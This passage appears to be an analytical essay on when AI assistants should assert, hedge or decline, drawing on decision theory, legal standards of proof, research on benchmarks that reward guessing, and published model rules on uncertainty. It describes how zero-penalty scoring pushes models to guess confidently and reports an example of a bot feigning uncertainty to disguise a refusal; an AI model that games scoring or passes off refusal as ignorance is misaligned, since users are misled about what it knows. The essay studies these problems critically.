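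### Whether chatbots assert at all

All these rules assume that the speaker can make assertions. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that current chatbots can't. They think a speaker can assert only if its words have the function of describing the world and the people it talks to can sanction it. Developers may give a model's words that function by training it to be correct, but Butlin and Viebahn think people can't sanction current chatbots.

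As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a speaker is open to sanction only if its listeners keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to the fact that they do, and losing credibility makes it worse off. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its credibility and it responds to them, but nobody would say that they had punished it, because losing credibility isn't bad for a thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn think losing credibility isn't bad for chatbots either, since there is little reason to believe that chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

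Williams and Bayne reply that a system can partly meet such conditions. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day may have little idea of what a reputation for honesty is, but she is doing something close to asserting. They call this "proto-assertion" and attribute it to chatbots too.

Others attribute the machine's assertion to a person who speaks through it, as a father makes a request through the young daughter he sends to the shop to ask for flour. This account fits a police department that endorses every fine its software issues. It fits a general chatbot less well, because no one at the company has seen the answer about the bridge, let alone endorsed it.

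*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe that can still give people knowledge, much as a scientific instrument can. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) denies that a chatbot can pass on knowledge as a person does by giving their word. People who cooperate in a conversation respect each other's aims, and anyone who shows this respect is owed it in return. Almotahari thinks nobody owes a language model that respect, so the model can't be showing it.

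*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) draws the more practical conclusion that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong, because a good thermometer gives its owner a reason to believe that it is cold outside even if the manufacturer has gone out of business.

A rule for assistants doesn't depend on settling this debate, because users rely on the answers either way. The debate does affect enforcement. Human experts are careful partly because they lose clients or their reputation when they are wrong. If nothing is bad for a chatbot, its developer has to supply that pressure through training and testing, and answer for the chatbot's mistakes.

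Williamson's rule allows speakers to assert only what they know. If an assistant has no beliefs, it knows nothing, and the rule would forbid all its unhedged answers, including "Paris is the capital of France". One solution is to apply the rule to the listener, as Charlie Pelling's "knowledge provision" account does for human speakers. An assistant could then assert only what a user could come to know by relying on it. It still couldn't assert "Your lottery ticket lost" based only on the odds, since a user can't come to know that from the odds.

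In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) proposes a rule for answers that could affect public debate or someone's health, liberty or legal status. A machine could answer yes or no only if it can show grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". If a citizen asks whether a minister is corrupt, the machine could not say yes just because it has been right 99% of the time. It would need to produce, for example, a committee's finding about particular payments and the standard by which those payments count as corruption. Jülich says the rule doesn't depend on whether models can assert.

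Jülich's rule is stricter than Williamson's, which lets people assert things they know but can't prove on the spot. Jülich's rule would make some answers much easier to check. But he cites an experiment in which providing sources and similar cues did not make people significantly more likely to verify an answer, so users would depend on auditors to check answers.

### Most pairs of medicines are safe

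An assistant that recognises a 15% chance of being wrong can hardly claim to know the answer, so under the knowledge and certainty rules it would hedge in both test cases, saying "I think it opened in 1932" and "They're probably safe together, but I don't know that". The reasonable-belief rule would let it assert both answers if 85% is enough for reasonable belief. Under the truth rule, 85 of every 100 such assertions would be proper and 15 improper, but the assistant couldn't tell which were which.

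The four rules treat the bridge and the medicines alike, except where a rule's standard varies with the context, as Vollet's does. Jülich's rule separates them because it applies to health but not to the ages of bridges. For the medicines, it would require the assistant to produce something like an entry in a drug-interaction database or answer "Undetermined", and it would not allow a hedge that still worked as a verdict.

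The knowledge rule is most useful against an error that confidence thresholds can miss. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 pairs of medicines that users ask about are safe to take together. An assistant with no information about any particular pair could answer "safe" every time with 90% confidence. It would be perfectly calibrated and more confident than the assistant in the test case, but it would miss all 100 dangerous pairs. Raising the threshold to 95% would stop it from answering, but not if 990 of the 1,000 pairs were safe. The knowledge rule would forbid the answer in both cases because the assistant is relying only on the odds, like someone who asserts before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose.

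For a user who has to decide immediately, the risk at 99% is the same whether the figure comes from medicines in general or from a leaflet about these two. But a user with time to check who reads "Yes, they're safe together" will naturally assume that the assistant has information about those two medicines, and may not call a pharmacist who could look them up in a minute. "Most pairs are safe, but I have nothing on this one" gives the same probability without that false impression.

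To write that sentence, the assistant has to be able to tell the two situations apart, and a single confidence figure is not enough for that. Developers can test this ability by asking about pairs known to be dangerous. If the assistant calls those pairs safe as confidently as it does the safe ones, its confidence reflects how common safe pairs are, and it should not give an unqualified answer about any pair.

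## Letting the cost of error set the threshold

Greenberg holds that how sure a speaker must be before asserting something depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, turns this idea into a formula. A developer can use it to set a higher threshold for the medicines than for the bridge, without first deciding whether an assistant knows either answer.

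Score a right answer as 1 point, declining as 0, and a wrong answer as a loss of L points, where L is the error penalty. A speaker whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score p − (1 − p) × L by giving it. This is better than the zero for declining when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the assistant should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Suppose a well-calibrated assistant is 60% sure of each of ten answers. If it gives all ten, it can expect six right and four wrong, which earns 2 points at a penalty of 1 but loses 6 points at a penalty of 3. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess is better than declining.

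### Postcodes, verdicts and treatments

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow described the rule for machines that recognise patterns. A machine that reads postcodes, for example, can pass a smudged envelope to a clerk instead of guessing. In the usual statement of Chow's rule, a misreading costs 1 and passing the item on costs a smaller amount, c. The machine should answer only when its best guess has a probability above 1 − c of being right. If the clerk's time costs a fifth as much as a misdirected letter, that probability must be above 80%.

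This is the same formula in different units. Compared with passing the envelope on, reading it correctly saves 0.2 and misreading it loses 0.8. An error therefore loses four times what a correct reading saves, so the threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%.

The machine can follow the rule without an exact probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it would make the same decision at 88% as at 96%, so it only has to determine correctly whether the probability is above 80%. Chow's strategy is best for someone who knows the true probabilities, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), warns that the rule is not appropriate for confidence scores estimated from data, because they are inexact. Every measure of a language model's confidence is such an estimate,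 so a developer who wants an 80% threshold has to test which reported confidence corresponds to being right 80% of the time.

Two years before Chow's paper, the law professor John Kaplan had applied similar reasoning to trials. A jury can make two mistakes, convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, sets out Kaplan's formula, under which a jury should convict when

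probability of guilt > 1 ÷ (1 + Dg/Di)

Here Di is the harm of convicting an innocent person and Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. The ratio compares how bad the two mistakes are. A jury that follows the formula won't necessarily acquit ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, because how often it makes each mistake also depends on which cases come to trial.

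The idea reached the US Supreme Court in *In re Winship* (1970). A judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a pocketbook, while admitting that the evidence did not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. New York law required only a preponderance of the evidence in such cases, and the justices ruled that this was not enough. In a separate opinion that cited Kaplan, Justice Harlan wrote that the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two mistakes. He reasoned that in a civil suit over money, wrongly favoring the defendant is generally no worse than wrongly favoring the plaintiff, so "more likely than not" is appropriate. Criminal courts need a higher standard because convicting an innocent person is far worse than freeing a guilty one.

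Doctors make a similar calculation when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and their threshold can be well below 50%. If a treatment does four times as much good to a sick patient as harm to a healthy one, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 20%.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of ordering a test, which gives a doctor two thresholds instead of one. Below the lower threshold the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one the doctor treats without testing, and in between the doctor tests. These choices resemble an assistant's options of declining, asserting and hedging, though the closest equivalent to a test is a web search rather than a hedge. An assistant that can look up the bridge in a few seconds should often do so before deciding how to word its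 answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that deciding when a search is worthwhile requires a model to recognise its own uncertainty.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models set the error penalty at zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is one reason models still hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state plausible falsehoods.

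Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Such a model can be used to sort true statements from false ones, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on this sorting task. The exact bound subtracts two corrections, which are small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities roughly match the training text. A model that can't tell real birthdays from invented ones will therefore produce invented ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

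"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a rough minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. When a sample contains many facts only once, there are probably many others that it doesn't contain at all, and a model can't work out a birthday it has never seen. Capital cities appear many times in the training text, so models rarely get them wrong.

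Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, so errors aren't inevitable in the finished assistant. But according to the second part of the argument, developers have little incentive to teach this. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing is the best policy however unsure the model is, because declining can never earn the point. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring if it guesses "September 10" and no chance if it says "I don't know."

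Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The more accurate model was o4-mini, although it made almost four times as many errors. A penalty of only a tenth of a point for each error would have reversed the order.

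They also checked how ten benchmarks on popular leaderboards treat "I don't know", mostly as these stood in June 2025:

| Benchmark | What earns the score | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | The right multiple-choice option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | The right option or an exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | A correct final answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | A correct answer | None |
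| SWE-bench | A software fix that works | None |
| IFEval | Following the instructions | None in practice |
| WildBench | A rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | Possibly some |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Under its instructions, the grader gives 5 or 6 to a "fair" reply that contains factual errors and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, so "I don't know" could easily get the lower rating.

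Ten benchmarks are a small selection, and some of them rarely give a model reason to decline. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as avoiding commas. The survey also can't show how much of the guessing results from the scoring. Developers train models in other ways too, and GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions even though this lowered its accuracy. But the argument explains why a company might hesitate to adopt a method that reduces errors but lowers its headline scores.

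#### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A question might end with a note that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should decline if it is less than 50% sure. Alternatively, declining can earn partial credit. If declining earns 0.75 of a point and wrong answers lose nothing, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The threshold is the same when a wrong answer loses 3 points and declining earns nothing.

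Examiners and researchers have long penalised errors, but tests of language models have usually applied the penalty in scoring without stating it in the question, so the model has to guess how cautious to be. A hidden penalty of 1 and a hidden penalty of 9 reward different replies to the same question, so a model can't get the best possible score under both unless it is always right. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess when errors matter little, as in a quiz, and decline to answer when they matter more, as in a clinic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) calls this adjustment "behavioral calibration".

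Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, because developers could ignore poor results on a separate hallucination test. In their trial, a simple method for reducing errors lowered four models' accuracy on ordinary questions but raised their scores when the questions included the scoring rules. This result supports their claim about incentives.

Open rubrics are less helpful outside tests. Users rarely attach a penalty to a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so someone else has to set it. The scoring also has no category for hedged answers. "I think it was 1932" has to count as right, wrong or declined, although it expresses less certainty than "1932".

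### Two thresholds instead of one

In an exam scheme described in Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, students give each answer a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3. A right answer earns that many marks, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* explains that level 1 is best for students who are less than 67% sure, level 2 for those between 67% and 80%, and level 3 above that. At exactly 80%, levels 2 and 3 both earn 1.2 marks on average. Gardner-Medwin's *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (2006) reports that University College London had used the scheme in 17 medical exams by then.

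Yona and colleagues think assistants should hedge when unsure, because declining to answer withholds too many right answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers, because its confidence, with an AUROC of 0.71, did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found for realistic factual questions, it would have to withhold about 28%. A model that hedges can give users those answers with a warning.

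A further proposal is to count only unhedged errors as hallucinations. This seems too lenient on hedged errors, since a user may act on "probably safe" and end up in hospital. It is better to penalize hedged errors too, but less than unhedged ones.

An assistant that may hedge needs one threshold for answering at all and a higher one for asserting. In both test cases, let an asserted right answer score 1 and a hedged one 0.7, because the user has to spend time checking it or relies on it less. The costs of error are invented for the example:

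| | Bridge | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and hedged | −0.5 | −3 |
| Wrong and asserted | −1 | −19 |
| Hedge above | 42% | 81% |
| Assert above | 63% | 98% |

For the bridge, hedging is better than declining when 0.7 × p is greater than 0.5 × (1 − p), so p has to exceed 0.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 42%. Compared with hedging, asserting adds 0.3 to the score if the answer is right and takes away another 0.5 if it is wrong, so it is better when p exceeds 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 63%. For the medicines, the same steps give thresholds of 3 ÷ 3.7, or 81%, for hedging and 16 ÷ 16.3, or 98%, for asserting.

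The assistant is 85% sure of both answers, and its expected scores are:

| | Bridge | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | 0.70 | −2.00 |
| Hedge | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The assistant should therefore say "It opened in 1932" about the bridge and "They're probably safe together, but check with a pharmacist first" about the medicines. If it could not hedge, the thresholds would be 50% for the bridge and 95% for the medicines, and it would decline the question about the medicines. Hedging lets the assistant answer more questions, though it gives fewer answers as plain assertions.

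The result for the bridge is fairly secure. With the other figures unchanged, an asserted error would have to cost more than 2.2 for hedging to be the better choice. The result for the medicines is much more fragile, because the assistant should decline if a hedged error cost 4 instead of 3. The figure of 3 assumes that the warning prevents about 84% of the harm a flat assertion would do, presumably because most users call the pharmacist. If users ignored the warning, a hedged error would cost as much as an asserted one, so hedging would have no advantage over asserting, and the assistant would have to be more than 95% sure before answering at all.

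The harm from an error also depends on which answer the assistant gives. Kalai and colleagues note that overstating a lift's capacity on a sign is worse than a small mistake that misleads a student. Understating the capacity would be safer than overstating it, since it only sends some people up the stairs. Wrongly telling a user that two medicines are dangerous together may lead only to a phone call to a pharmacist, although it is worse if the user stops a treatment they need. An assistant could reasonably warn a user at a much lower confidence than it would need to reassure them.

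### One threshold for each claim

Many answers contain more than one claim. Suppose a user asks for the history of the bridge, and the assistant writes ten claims, each with 95% confidence. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. For the whole answer to be correct 95% of the time, the assistant would need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim.

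Under the theory in Kalai and colleagues' paper, a reply with even one falsehood counts as an error. An assistant that applied a 75% threshold to whole replies on that basis would withhold this history, although on average nine and a half of its ten claims are true. If it applied the threshold to each claim instead, it could assert the claims it is sure of, hedge the doubtful ones and leave out the rest.

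Suppose instead that the assistant is 99% sure of nine claims and 60% sure of the tenth, the name of the engineer. The chance that all ten are true is about 55%. If the assistant hedges only the name, the chance that everything it asserts is true rises to 91%. If it ended the reply with a general warning such as "some details may be wrong", the warning would be true, but the user wouldn't know which detail to check.

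Yona and colleagues recommend hedging specific details, such as a single date or line of code, partly to answer the objection that users dislike constant hedging.

Claims are often not independent. If the assistant has confused two bridges with similar names, most of its ten claims may be wrong. If the ten claims were either all true or all false, the chance that everything is true would be 95%, instead of the 60% for independent claims. The assistant should then hedge the claim that the others depend on, by saying "I'm assuming you mean the bridge in Sydney." Some errors also do more harm than others. A wrong opening year in the history would do little harm, but a wrong weight limit could lead a driver to take a lorry onto a bridge that can't hold it.

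### Who decides what an error costs?

The formula is simple once someone has supplied the costs. Most objections to it concern where those costs come from.

#### The assistant rarely knows the stakes

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) gives the example of a person's birthday. A mistake usually doesn't matter, but it could be very harmful if hospital staff need the date to verify that a patient is getting the right treatment. The request might be worded the same way in both cases.

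An assistant can set its threshold using the average cost of an error across everyone likely to ask. Suppose an error costs 1 for 99 of every 100 users, who want to send a card, and 200 for the remaining one, who works in a hospital. The average is about 3, which gives a threshold of 75%. That is the best single threshold if the assistant can't tell the users apart, but it is too cautious for the people sending cards, who need only 50%, and far too low for the hospital worker, who needs 99.5%. A better reply would treat the two groups differently: "I think it's 4 May, but use the patient's records if this is for treatment." The assistant could also ask what the date is for, but users would soon tire of being asked every time.

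#### Users want different things

Two people may ask about the same medicines for the same reason and still need different answers. A pharmacist who wants a quick second opinion can make better use of an uncertain answer than a patient who is alone at midnight.

Here a hedge that includes a probability has an advantage over both asserting and declining, because users can apply their own thresholds to it. If the assistant says "about 85%", a user who would lose 1 from a mistake can act on the answer, and one who would lose 9 can look further. The assistant doesn't have to know which of them is asking. But users need to understand the figure and have some idea of how much a mistake would harm them. The patient may not know that a bad combination can cause internal bleeding, in which case the assistant should mention that too.

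#### A standard that varies may be unfair

Ligertwood objects that criminal law keeps one standard of proof whatever the consequences. He imagines a man of bad character, with no job and no family to support, on trial for burglary after a series of break-ins. A jury that weighed the consequences might decide that convicting him would do little harm even if he were innocent, but acquitting him would do enormous harm if he were guilty, and it could then convict him on slight evidence.

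Kaplan accepted that the required probability would vary with the crime and even the defendant. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, this was one of his reasons for not giving jurors a number. But he wanted to keep a defendant's criminal record from them, even though on his theory it would affect how bad a wrong verdict would be. The notes suggest that this was inconsistent, because he wanted jurors to hear about mandatory minimum sentences, which affect this too. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, rejected the general use of mathematical methods in trials, partly because they conflict with other important values.

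One way to avoid the unfairness is to judge how serious an error would be by the kind of question instead of the kind of person. Harlan did this by distinguishing civil from criminal cases. Australian civil courts have gone somewhat further. In *Briginshaw* (1938), a divorce case about alleged adultery, Justice Dixon wrote that the seriousness of an allegation and of its consequences affects whether a court should consider it proved. But Ligertwood notes that judges in road accident cases are not supposed to consider whether the defendant is rich or insured. An assistant could likewise require more confidence for questions about medicines than for questions about bridges, without using the way a particular user writes to guess how much they have to lose. It should still consider what users choose to reveal, such as a pregnancy or kidney disease.

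#### Declining can also do harm

The formula gives declining a score of zero, which assumes that a user who gets no answer is no worse off. But the user asking about the medicines may skip a dose they need. If this harm lowers the average score for declining to −1, hedging becomes better than declining at 54% instead of 81%. The threshold for asserting stays at 98%, because it depends only on how asserting compares with hedging. Harm from declining is therefore a reason to hedge more often, but not to assert more often.

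#### Someone has to choose

Weighing one kind of error against another involves a value judgement, and reasonable people disagree. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one gives a threshold of 91% for a conviction. In 1972 an official committee on English criminal law wrote that convicting the guilty is as much in the public interest as acquitting the innocent. Ligertwood points out that on this view Kaplan's formula gives a threshold of only 50%.

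A developer who chooses a threshold directly is still judging how bad an error is, because any threshold t implies an error penalty of t ÷ (1 − t). Setting the threshold at 80% means treating an error as four times as bad as a right answer is good. Radiologists who recommend a biopsy when the chance of cancer is above 2% are in effect treating a missed cancer as about 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Stating the penalty at least lets other people dispute it. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues observe that this ranking is vague. It is compatible with any penalty, and so any threshold, above zero.

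Developers could set the penalty for wrong answers, since they train the models, but their interests differ from their users'. A company that wants its assistant to seem knowledgeable may set the penalty too low. One that fears lawsuits may set it too high, because a patient harmed by a wrong answer is more likely to sue than one who got no answer and skipped a dose. Users know their own circumstances best, but few would want to specify a penalty before asking about a bridge, and those asking about medicines may not know what could go wrong.

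Dividing the task probably makes the most sense. Developers could publish default costs for everyday questions and let users ask for bolder or more cautious answers. For questions where a mistake could injure someone, pharmacists, doctors or regulators should set the costs, because they know how often each kind of harm occurs and how serious it is. A user could still ask for a best guess about the medicines, but the assistant should give it with a warning.

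## What AI developers tell their models about uncertainty

AI developers mostly leave it to the model to weigh errors. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and Microsoft published its own in September 2026, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to be open about their doubts, but neither specifies how confident a model must be to assert an answer.

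The rules described here come from the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI has since revised at least three times.

### When to mention doubt, and how

OpenAI (2025) tells the model to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The model should consider how unsure it is and what a wrong answer could do to the user, from minor embarrassment to serious physical harm. When a mistake could do real damage, it should be more cautious and state its doubts more explicitly.

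OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It says the model should respond to this ranking by trying to become more certain, through further reasoning or tools, and not by hiding its doubts. For example, a model asked for the population of Paraguay should search the web, because the figure from its training is probably out of date.

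If doubt remains, the model should express it in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. OpenAI suggests "I don't know" when the model has no leading guess, "I think" or "It might be" when it has one with a "decent likelihood of being wrong", and phrases such as "If my sources are correct" when the source of the doubt matters. For uncertain quantities, OpenAI prefers round numbers and ranges. For example, it approves of saying that "over 100 species" of large animals died out in the last ice age, but counts "127 species" as a violation. A less precise answer is more likely to be right, as when an assistant says "the early 1930s" instead of 1932. OpenAI's approved answer about Paraguay, "approximately 6,972,807", doesn't follow this advice.

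Under a separate rule on accuracy, a model that "lacks sufficient confidence" in its response should use a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. It should also leave out doubtful details that the user doesn't need.

### The hashes of "hello" and "gremlin"

OpenAI illustrates these rules with MD5, a procedure that turns any text into a string of 32 characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the text changes the whole hash, and computing the hash takes 64 rounds of exact arithmetic. But programming tutorials often use the word "hello" as an example, so its hash appears widely on the web and a model may have memorized it.

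A model asked for the hash of "hello" may state it without qualification, or recommend a dedicated tool and then give the hash from memory. An answer that puts "If I remember correctly" before the right hash has "minor issues", presumably because the model has no good reason to doubt itself. A model asked for the hash of "gremlin", which it has not memorised, should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe it's" is a violation, and giving one without any qualification is worse. Both wrong answers give the hash of "hello" instead.

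OpenAI therefore treats needless hedging as a fault too, though a smaller one. On a hard mathematics problem, it likewise counts both a confident wrong solution and "This question is too hard for me" as violations. It finds only minor issues if the model reaches a wrong answer but names the assumption it isn't sure of, or if it tries several approaches and admits it couldn't solve the problem. Treating these two responses equally doesn't quite fit the ranking, which places giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one. The reason may be that a user can check a named assumption but can't do anything with a wrong hash.

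The hash examples don't show what a model should do with an answer that is 85% likely to be right. A model either remembers a hash and is almost certain of it, or guesses with about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right. Thresholds of 10%, 50% and 95% would therefore all produce the replies that OpenAI wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in its latest revision have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

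### Who can switch the rules off

The rule on expressing uncertainty is a "guideline", OpenAI's weakest kind of instruction, which the context of a conversation can implicitly override. For example, repeated requests for one-word answers might imply that the user wants no hedges. The rules against lying and factual errors are stronger, because only an explicit instruction can override them. OpenAI counts it as lying to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. The hurried user who asks about the two medicines should therefore still hear about a 15% chance that the combination is unsafe.

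Users also can't assume that "I'm not sure" always means the model is unsure. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and told it to keep this from users. When a user asks whether it runs on GPT-4, OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI also wants the model to answer as if it didn't know in other cases, such as when the answer could help someone make a chemical weapon. The reasons for secrecy may be good, especially for weapons, but such replies disguise a refusal as a lack of knowledge. If the model said "I can't discuss that" instead, users could at least take "I'm not sure" literally. OpenAI objects that a refusal can itself confirm what a determined questioner suspects.

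### Three revisions

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision of 18 August 2026 clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. Such premises can make a confident answer misleading. For instance, if a user asks who designed the upper deck of a bridge that has only one deck, naming the bridge's engineer would reinforce the mistake.

In August OpenAI also removed outdated guidance for models that did not reason before answering, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The release notes give only the section's title.

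On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules, but the guidance on uncertainty may well have survived, because the 2025 version placed it under honesty rather than style. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though not necessarily to its current wording.

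### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI writes principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, sounding neither more nor less sure than it is, and warns it against being deliberately vague.

Calibration is easier to check than most of what OpenAI asks for, but an assistant can be calibrated at any threshold for answering. One that answers every question, and says so when it is only 30% sure, is as well calibrated as one that declines whenever it is less than 90% sure. Anthropic's requirement, like the forensic commission's, covers how honestly a speaker reports doubt but not when the speaker should decline to answer.

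The warning against vagueness rules out a common way of avoiding blame. An assistant that is 85% sure the two medicines are safe together could reply that interactions depend on many factors and that the user should consult a professional. That reply is true, but it hides what the assistant thinks. An assistant that has no information about the two medicines can still answer clearly by saying "I don't know whether these two are safe together."

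OpenAI makes a similar point with a question about why one company wants to buy another. The model should pass on what has been reported about the motive and add that neither company has confirmed it, rather than state a motive as fact or say only that "it's hard to say."

### The case for judgment

The best argument for leaving out a number is that any single number would suit very few questions. Under the earlier assumptions, the threshold for asserting was 63% for the bridge and 98% for the medicines. A developer could write a separate threshold for each subject, but no table written in advance could cover every detail that affects the harm, such as the dose, the user's age and whether the user has already taken the tablets. A model can pick these details up from the conversation.

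A numerical threshold is also only as reliable as the confidence estimates it is applied to. Kim and Kang found that an answer's token probability can change greatly with the text before it. A developer who told a model to assert answers above 80% on that measure would get arbitrary results from a precise rule. Speakers can also adjust their estimates to fit a threshold they know about. Kevin Speer, the surgeon in *Griffin*, put his preferred explanation at 51%, just above what a civil case requires.

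OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends its lists of considerations as a way to help a model decide grey areas consistently "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". OpenAI also expects reliability to depend increasingly on skills that rules can't fully capture, and it lists communicating uncertainty well as the first of these.

Other arguments in the same essay support using numbers. OpenAI says it writes detailed rules partly because a model has only the conversation to go on, which rarely includes the user's full situation, and specific guidance makes its behaviour more predictable. It also argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine which tradeoffs a model should make. A more capable model might estimate the risk of internal bleeding better, but that estimate wouldn't settle how many unnecessary calls to a pharmacist are worth making to prevent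 one case. Someone has to set that number, because an instruction to "use judgment" leaves it to whatever the model absorbed in training.

In its proposals for better benchmarks, OpenAI suggested that confidence thresholds could be a more objective way to measure responsible behaviour, The Decoder reports. The company would tell a model the penalty for an error in a test, but it doesn't publish even rough penalties for errors on the questions that users ask.

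A developer that leaves numbers out of its rules could still let the model put them in its answers, so the default against percentages needs a separate justification. "About 85%" may suggest a precision that the model lacks, and few people want statistics with a casual answer about a bridge. But without percentages, "I think" has to cover everything from just over 50% to near certainty, a range that US intelligence analysts divide among several terms. A user who needs 95% certainty that medicines are safe can't tell whether "I think they're safe" meets that standard. The user can ask for a figure but may not think to. For medicines, an assistant would do better to offer one unprompted, provided its developer has tested how accurate such figures are.

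### An order without distances

Kalai and colleagues called OpenAI's ranking vague, and the scores used earlier for the bridge and the medicines show how much it leaves open. All three sets of scores in this table follow OpenAI's order. The last column is the same as the one before it, except that a hedged error costs 4 instead of 3:

| | Bridge | Medicines | Medicines, costlier hedged error |
|---|---|---|---|
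| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 | −3 | −4 |
| Confident wrong answer | −1 | −19 | −19 |
| Best reply at 85% | Assert | Hedge | Decline |

A model that is 85% sure could therefore assert, hedge or decline and still follow the ranking. The ranking determines the choice only when the model is certain that its answer is right or certain that it is wrong. Otherwise, asserting is best even at 10% confidence if a right answer is valuable enough, and declining is best even at 99% if errors are harmful enough.

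OpenAI could reply that the model is meant to consider how harmful an error would be as well as the ranking. The model would then rightly be more cautious about the medicines than about the bridge. But this doesn't determine how much more cautious it should be, which is the only difference between the three columns.

OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong answer, but this order is doubtful in some cases. For example, "I think these may be dangerous together, so call a pharmacist" can be wrong and still do the user less harm than no answer, if the user would otherwise have taken two medicines at random from the cupboard.

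### "Would (or should)"

The forensic commission objected to "reasonable certainty" because each witness could interpret the phrase in their own way. OpenAI's rule of thumb is better because it refers to what the user will do, which is something outside the speaker.

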